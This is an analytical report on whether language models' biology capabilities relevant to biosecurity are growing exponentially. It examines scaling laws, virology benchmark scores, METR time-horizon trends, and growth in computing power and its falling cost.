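# Will language models keep getting better at biology that matters for biosecurity? The evidence for and against continued exponential progress

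## What does the assumption of exponential progress claim?

Many forecasts of biological risk from artificial intelligence (AI) assume that large language models will keep getting better at biology at an exponential rate. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, explicitly states that AI capabilities will "continue to exponentially progress" as long as there is enough data.

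A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose AI system that developers train mainly on text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the predictions more accurate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, so models learn virology and genetic engineering without needing separate training in biology.

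Biosecurity means preventing people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents deliberately or without authority. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. A biosecurity-relevant capability is an ability in biology that helps legitimate research and could also help someone cause serious harm. One example is the ability to work out why an experiment failed, which is as useful to a malicious group as to a vaccine laboratory. Biologists call research that can be used in both ways "dual use".

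### Plans, laboratory work and two kinds of model

Biological planning means choosing, ordering and correcting the steps of biological work, not carrying them out. A protocol, the written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, is a product of planning. Carrying it out takes materials, equipment, manual skill and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. Anthropic gives the example of the subtle visual cues a scientist uses to time a reaction. Someone must also make and test biological designs created on a computer to learn whether they work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

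The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a person at the bench can describe a problem to an LLM and get immediate advice, some of which may be know-how that no manual contains. Trials with human participants have begun to measure how much this helps.

LLMs also differ from biological AI models, which developers train on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biological AI models typically return a structure, a sequence or a score, and using them well has taken specialist training. LLMs are reducing the need for that training. *Risky Business*, a survey of emerging risks by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that plain-language interfaces now let people without deep technical training use powerful biological design tools.

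LLMs can operate such tools themselves. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use tools, such as web search or a program for running code, to work through a task with many steps. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested how well agents use protein-design models. Their test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and with people. It scores planning separately from execution on the computer. The two best models' plans were more complete than those of 11 human experts, but the experts matched or beat every model at running the design tool. Cai and colleagues still judged the models inconsistent, including at planning.

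Seven of the 15 models refused every task, and the averages include only the questions that a model agreed to answer. These seven included the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, so the results probably understate what the best models of the time could do.

### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

Exponential progress means that a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period, so it has a fixed doubling time. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. S-shaped growth is almost exponential at first, but its increases shrink after an inflection point and it levels off below a ceiling. In the table, all three quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles, and the S-shaped one nearly doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100.

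| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After three periods, the exponential quantity is 8 and the S-shaped one is 7.5, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After ten periods, the exponential quantity is 11 times the S-shaped one. It is therefore hard to tell from early data alone which curve a quantity is following.

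The claim also depends on which quantity is growing. A test score cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. As scores approach that limit, the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, and METR's original study found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

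The tasks behind that figure are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the best-known evidence of exponential progress does not come from biology. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

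### What a scaling law predicts

The usual reason for expecting the trend to go on is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out influential early versions, and it is the only work that Pannu and colleagues cite for their statement about exponential progress. The most popular form today comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models in 2022 to study how best to spend a given amount of computing power:

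L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the model's size in parameters, and D is the amount of training data in tokens. E is the error that scaling can't remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, a, b and E from many training runs.

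The gains shrink as computing power grows. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found faults in the original estimates and re-estimated the formula as L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 tokens of training text per parameter, roughly the ratio their fit recommends, the predicted error is 2.53. Making both the model and its data ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the error to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase lowers it to 1.96, and one more to 1.88. The successive improvements are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.08.

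The same holds over time. Suppose model size grows by a factor of g each year, so that N = N₀ × g^t after t years. The size term then equals (A/N₀^a) × g^(−at), which shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The data term does too if the amount of data grows exponentially. Exponentially growing inputs therefore reduce the removable error by a steady percentage each year, while the absolute reduction gets smaller. If the inputs grow more slowly than exponentially, the percentage reduction also gets smaller.

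According to research cited in *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most better techniques seem to lower the error without changing the exponents a and b. Long-range extrapolation is also unreliable. For each of four published sets of training runs, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found curves that fit at least as well as the standard method's curve. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. Equally good fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given error that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice on balancing model size and data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

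None of this settles how fast abilities grow, because error in predicting text is not the same as ability. Small reductions in error can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a plan wrong 2% of the time, independently of the other steps, has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. Halving the error rate to 1% raises that to about 69 steps. If the error rate halved every year, the length of plan the model could manage would double every year, even though each halving removed less error than the one before. Real mistakes are not independent, though, and the error per step may stop falling at some level above zero.

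*From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore leaves open whether exponential growth in effective computing power could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. A scaling law is compatible with exponential progress but does not establish it, so the citation Pannu and colleagues give supports continued improvement better than it supports their word "exponentially".

### The assumption as a chain of four links

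Applied to biosecurity, the assumption combines four claims:

1. Inputs keep growing: developers go on multiplying the computing power and other resources behind each generation of models.
2. More input yields better biological planning, and not only better prediction of text or better computer code.
3. Enough data exists to make use of the larger models and budgets.
4. Better scores change what people can do.

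Each claim could be false while the others are true. For example, chip factories could keep expanding while developers run short of useful text. Good biology datasets are also scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies study. The relevant measure of what people can do is uplift, which is how much better they do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a literature review whose main theme is the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk.

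Suppose a student uses an LLM to plan a routine cell-culture experiment. Even if the model's benchmark scores rise steeply each year and the student's written plans improve, the cultures will keep dying if the student's technique lets in contamination. If the technique is fine but developers have run out of useful new data, the plans will stop improving, and so will the student's results.

The forecast needs all four claims to be true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, and the claims were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. A false claim would undermine the forecast of continued exponential growth, but models would keep the abilities they already have. If those abilities are already dangerous, even slow improvement would increase the danger.

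### Who relies on the assumption, and who doubts it

Developers rely on at least a weak version of this assumption. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. This reasoning depends on models continuing to improve, but not at any particular rate.

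The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how fast models are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months and added that two newer models had substantially exceeded even that trend. An estimate that changes this much is a poor basis for predicting precise dates, although in this case the earlier figure understated the speed of progress.

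Forecasters use the assumption most directly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the seven-month doubling to 2030 and projects systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Estimates of biological risk often depend on the trend less directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic rose fivefold under the assumption that LLMs had gained several specific abilities. Estimates like this don't predict when LLMs will gain those abilities, so people use the trend for that.

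*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and places the inflection point, after which growth slows, in June 2025. Ge and colleagues suggest that the apparent exponential is a product of separate S-curves. On this account, gains from larger models began to level off, and then training models to reason step by step started a new burst of progress. Continued exponential growth would need further breakthroughs, which are not guaranteed, though Ge and colleagues still regard it as plausible.

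Later measurements count against the date that Ge and colleagues proposed for the slowdown. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls guessing that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecaster concluded that the guess had been too low. These results don't rule out a ceiling, since an S-curve with a higher ceiling would also fit them.

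## How fast have models improved at biology, and is the growth exponential?

Most of the evidence about models' progress in biology comes from question-and-answer tests. Evaluators have given some of these tests to successive generations of models, so there are several years of results to compare. The most useful results come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which the leading models are still well short of a perfect score.

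### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' abilities in biology, built the VCT to measure practical knowledge of virology. According to SecureBio, the test's 322 questions focus on troubleshooting experiments that have gone wrong. Some questions require tacit knowledge, and some require reading an image. They cover laboratory methods with dual-use potential but exclude overtly hazardous material. The designers also tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

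A typical question describes a scenario and asks which factors to change and which are irrelevant, according to Cai's 2025 talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Some of SecureBio's tests ask for a free answer and mark it against a rubric. Others list options and give credit only for selecting every correct one, a format that Cai's example fits. With five options there are 31 possible selections, so a random selection would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. Someone who knows most of the answer but not all of it also gets no credit.

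Expert scores are therefore low. Ho and Berg quote an average of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason step by step, scored 43.8% in April 2025, about twice the experts' average. Later OpenAI models have scored higher.

| Date | Model | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% |
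| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |
| Between June and November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 58% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% |

Cai reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already matched the median virologist on the test. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken it. SecureBio had seen only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, do this. Once a model outscores every expert, comparing it with them can't show further improvement, although its score can still rise.

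The latest figure, 61%, comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model, and this score belongs to one without the separate filters (classifiers) that block hazardous biological requests. The score is also refusal-corrected, meaning SecureBio computed it only on the questions the model agreed to answer. Both choices suit measuring what the model knows, but they make the score a poor guide to the help an ordinary user would get, because the public version has the filters on.

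Refusals can distort comparisons between models. On another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 but refused over 90% of the questions. Its score is therefore based on a small share of the test, which may not be representative. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the VCT, so its 52.0% covers the whole test.

### The UK series and the saturated tests

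The UK government's AISI has published a series that starts earlier, in 2022, and covers more of biology. AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general biological knowledge. It keeps them private, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. People with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience set the baseline.

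AISI reports scores relative to that baseline. A score of 0 matches the experts, and +0.6 is 60% better. Models scored about −0.4 in 2022, overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024 and reached about +0.6 in 2025. In AISI's chart the experts score 38%, so the models would have scored about 23% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. These conversions are approximate, because elsewhere AISI gives a range of roughly 40–50% for PhD holders.

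A score measured relative to experts still has a maximum, though it is less obvious. If experts score 38%, a perfect model can be at most 163% better. Models are closer to the maximum on AISI's troubleshooting questions, where experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, earning about 84% of the available marks. They therefore had little room left to improve by the end of the series, which covers systems released up to October 2025.

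Other biology tests reached their ceilings earlier. Ho and Berg, who examined the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in June 2025, found that developers most often used the VCT and parts of two other public benchmarks:

- **The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP)** has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology part. They test hazardous knowledge in textbook style. Its creators meant it mainly to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge.
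- **The Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench)** tests skills that a research assistant needs, such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols.

By then, models had largely saturated WMDP and the LAB-Bench parts, and only the VCT still had room for improvement. On most of the public tests that Ho and Berg charted, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them about two years later. Six months after that analysis, Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

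Saturation makes it harder to draw a growth curve. A score that has risen quickly to 95% must then flatten even if models are still improving, so the flattening is not evidence of a slowdown. Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, on which the same models score low. LAB-Bench now has a more difficult successor, and SecureBio has revised the VCT to make shortcuts less useful. Any long-term curve therefore has to be pieced together from overlapping tests that each cover a few years.

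Writing harder questions may not work indefinitely. Evaluators usually collect knowledge from specialists and check whether a model has it too. A test whose answer key comes from experts can show that a model agrees with them, but it can't give credit for a correct answer to a question the experts would have got wrong. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes understanding the abilities of AI that exceeds all human experts as a pressing problem.

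### SecureBio's dashboard and the latest results

SecureBio's Trends in Biology dashboard tracks models from nine developers on over a dozen measures, across more than three years. SecureBio runs the tests in identical configurations so that the results are comparable. The dashboard also combines many tests into a single Bio Capabilities Index, built with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure from the research group Epoch AI.

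Indexes of this kind use a statistical model from educational testing that gives each AI model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. An AI model's predicted score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because some AI models have taken both an old test and its harder replacement, the calculation can place all the models on one scale, including those that never took the same test. A new test can extend the scale upward when an old one saturates.

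Epoch's index has no natural zero or unit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and because the scale has no natural zero, we can't conclude that Astra is 2.5% more capable. Such an index can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down relative to its own past, but not whether ability is growing exponentially, because a steady rise of a few points a year could mean that the underlying ability grows by a constant amount or by a constant factor.

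The most recent large assessment found uneven progress. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026 and published the results in December. SecureBio concluded that they showed mixed changes relative to earlier models, without a distinct step change in biological capabilities:

| Test | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| VCT and its revised version | Practical virology | About 3 points above GPT-6 Astra |
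| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with certain human pathogens | Modest improvement |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common molecular biology techniques | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | Lower |

The model scored about 61% on both versions of the VCT. This is mild evidence that it didn't rely on shortcuts in the older version's questions, since the newer version makes those shortcuts harder to use.

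The falls do not mean that progress in biology has stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra is one model, released soon after its predecessor, and developers can trade a little performance in one area for more in another. Gains have also come at different times on different tests. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5, but its VCT score was only about two points higher, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In November, the VCT score rose and the World-Class Biology score fell. These tests therefore do not measure a single biological ability that rises by a fixed factor with each release.

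SecureBio also uses a test without a fixed ceiling, ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads the papers about a published biological AI tool and tries to rebuild it. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82%. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task, so its copy sometimes outperformed the original. The test has existed for too few generations of models to show a trend.

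### Three curves through two scores

The VCT scores can show how little a short record reveals about the shape of growth. The first and last entries in the table, 43.8% and about 61%, are 19 months apart. With t as the number of months since April 2025, all three of these formulas pass through both:

- Straight line: score = 43.8 + 0.905 × t
- Exponential: score = 43.8 × 1.0176^t
- S-curve with a ceiling of 100%: score = 100 / (1 + 1.283 × 0.964^t)

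Extending each formula beyond November 2026 gives the following scores.

| Months after November 2026 | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 12 | 71.9% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| 24 | 82.7% | 92.7% | 79.0% |
| 36 | 93.6% | 114.3% | 85.4% |
| 48 | 104.5% | 140.8% | 90.1% |

After a year, the highest and lowest predictions differ by less than five points. The exponential passes 100% after about 28 months, in early 2029, and the straight line does so after about 43 months. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so each curve must stop fitting before it gets there. The exponential's implied doubling time of about 40 months is not useful for comparing biology with software, because a score already above 50% cannot double.

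The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, are a better quantity to follow than the score. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling while the score levels off. They roughly doubled in 19 months, from 0.78 (43.8/56.2) at a score of 43.8% to 1.56 (61/39) at 61%. Two more doublings at the same pace would bring the score to about 76% in mid-2028 and 86% in early 2030, a gain of 15 points and then 10.

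The S-curve in the table is an example of this case, in which the odds multiply steadily. The same progress therefore looks exponential on one scale and like a slowdown on another, and which scale to use depends partly on what we want to count.

AISI's series gives a broadly similar pace. Assuming experts scored 38%, the models' odds of earning a mark rose from about 0.3 in 2022 to about 1.6 in 2025, doubling roughly every 15 months. A higher expert baseline would shorten the doubling time somewhat. The two tests differ in content and marking, and their results agree only loosely, but both are consistent with the odds doubling in somewhat more than a year.

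Neither establishes that the odds grow at a constant rate. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the curve. The scores in between those points provide a test. The three formulas predict about 54–55% for April 2026 and 56–57% for June, but the measured scores were 52% and 54%. Both are below all three curves, by more than the curves differ from one another. At face value, the scores suggest acceleration, with a gain of about 8 points in the 12 months to April 2026 and 9 points in the next 7 months.

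Differences in testing could produce much of this pattern. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology. In the June comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The two results for versions of GPT-5.5 differ by almost six points, twice the VCT gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, and the 54% in the table is the result without it. The human baseline has also shifted slightly, from the 22.1% that Ho and Berg quote to 21.6% on SecureBio's latest chart.

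The limited number of questions also makes the scores uncertain. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points either way for GPT-5.5's VCT score, after running the test at least ten times. That margin doesn't account for how the score might change with a different set of 322 questions. If the questions are a random sample of possible virology problems, the standard error of a 61% score is up to 2.7 points. Comparisons between two models on the same questions are more precise, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Still, a three-point gain is only modest evidence of general improvement, and far too little to distinguish one growth curve from another.

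### Time horizons in software and other fields

Unlike a test score, METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling. To estimate it, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. In METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes.

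The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster. A model with a four-hour horizon may still fail at work that takes a person four hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed lacked the background knowledge of someone already in the job.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. The original estimate was seven months, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found a doubling time of about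 3.6 months and a horizon of about one human working week for GPT-6 Astra. The longest horizon measured a year earlier was about five hours, and an increase from 5 to 40 hours is three doublings.

The numbers for individual models are much less certain than the trend. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. The interval was wide because METR's earlier set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The newest update adds longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the data and allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every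 model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but the available data did not allow a test of this.

A constant doubling time also need not mean constant progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in time horizons would have exaggerated progress while the leading models were moving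 through the 2-to-30-minute range. This doesn't explain the fast growth since then, when horizons were already measured in hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. For most of them, it used published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The table compares its results with the other estimates to show how much the pace of improvement can vary between fields.

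| Field | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, METR's estimate from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Software, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, mathematics and science questions, 2025 comparison | 2–6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
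| Self-driving cars, 2025 comparison | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. METR also warned that benchmarks may favor fast-moving fields, because researchers tend to build tests where they expect progress soon.

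The cybersecurity figures show how a set of tasks can become too easy to measure further progress. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text each model may process per task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon.

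### The missing series for biology

A search of work up to December 2026 found no equivalent series in biology, though one may exist. METR's comparison had no dedicated biology benchmark. Its closest entry was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology. The method was ceasing to work on GPQA because, as models approached the maximum score, their success on a question stopped depending on how long it took a person to answer. METR listed the protocol questions from LAB-Bench only as a possible future experiment.

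Most biology tests are too short to support a time horizon. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) describe existing ones as mostly questions and answers or isolated analyses. Their benchmark, *BixBench3*, is the longest in biology that they know of, measured by running time and the amount of text that models process. It gives an agent the raw data from a published study and instructions on the methods, then checks whether the agent can reproduce the results. The 20 tasks come from ordinary biological research and require 138 separate outputs, such as tables of gene activity.

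Agents worked on each task for an average of 6.8 hours. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the outputs closely enough to keep their scientific meaning, and three others scored 46% or 47%. Averaged over all models, the success rate was 30% for outputs one step from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away and 24% for those at least three steps away. The outputs furthest from the data were the hardest, as a time-horizon model would predict, but those one step away were harder than those two steps away, so the number of steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

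BixBench3 comes closer to extended scientific work than the VCT does, but it doesn't show how models' time horizons in biology have grown. A time horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, whereas Koch and colleagues measured how long the agents took. They also tested all the models in a single round. They do note that each task combines analyses like those that individually challenged models only a year earlier, which is a sign of fast progress but doesn't establish a rate.

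The claim of exponential progress in biology therefore rests on an analogy with software, mathematics and cybersecurity. The analogy has some support, because the same general-purpose models produce all these results, and Cai observes that trends in biology tests seem to line up with those elsewhere. Much biological planning also consists of reading, reasoning and writing code, which models have quickly become better at. But METR found the slowest progress in self-driving, where success depends, as it often does in biology, on a physical environment that is expensive to test in. Many biological plans also lack an answer that a computer can check. Faisal reports that no model in METR's November update met the standard for work that depends on judgment.

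By a rough calculation, the same two VCT scores are compatible with very different rates of time-horizon growth. If every question took a person equally long and METR's formula applied, the doubling of the odds over 19 months could be converted into growth of a time horizon, but only with a value for β, which nobody appears to have measured for the VCT. If β were 0.6, as in METR's software tasks, the horizon would have doubled about every 16 months. If β were 0.25, the level below which METR considers time horizons no longer meaningful, it would have doubled about every 7 months. Over three years, the horizon would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and about 35-fold at the faster one.

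## Are the causes of the improvement still growing?

Language models improve when developers use more computing power, use it more efficiently and discover better methods. Developers were still doing all three at the end of 2026. Growth in computing power had slowed since 2023, but at least one leading developer seemed to be improving its models much faster than before.

### Computing power

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge led by Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales figures include its next generation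 of chips, Rubin.

The slowdown has a large effect if training runs grow in step with chip sales. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, sixfold annual growth in computing power lowers the removable error by about 27% a year, and 2.5-fold annual growth lowers it by about 15%. Computing power takes 2.6 years to grow a hundredfold at the faster rate and five years at the slower one.

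Leading developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by taking a larger share of it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that OpenAI's spending on computing grew threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a developer's share can't keep growing indefinitely. A company that held 10% of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would need all of it within about five years.

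None of these figures measures ability in biology. A chip's buyer may use it to train a model, answer customers' questions or generate video. Even when the chip is used for training, the scaling law gives only the model's error in predicting text.

### The cost of a given score

Efficiency is harder to measure than chip sales, and the estimates differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives the same trend as a fall of about 47% each quarter since 2023.

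One of the five is the hardest part of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. This 750-fold fall is far from typical, since the average rate of 13-fold a year would give a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

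*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for the models' quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than tokens got cheaper. The estimated price trend also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the trend by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the trend's size. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from a 3.2-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark to a possible 1,000-fold yearly fall in token prices at some levels of performance.

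Roodman and Zhu could both be right. Roodman fixes a score and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Last year's abilities can become very cheap while people who want the newest abilities keep paying about as much per task.

For biosecurity, the falling cost of a fixed score means that more people can afford an ability that already exists. It doesn't show that the best models are getting better, because the calculation holds the score constant. Cheaper computing does help developers indirectly, because they can run more experiments and let models reason for longer on the same budget. Newer chips add to this. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, Roodman's benchmarks contain little biology apart from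 some multiple-choice questions in GPQA, and none of them tests whether a model can plan an experiment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI research itself has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

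According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's public estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

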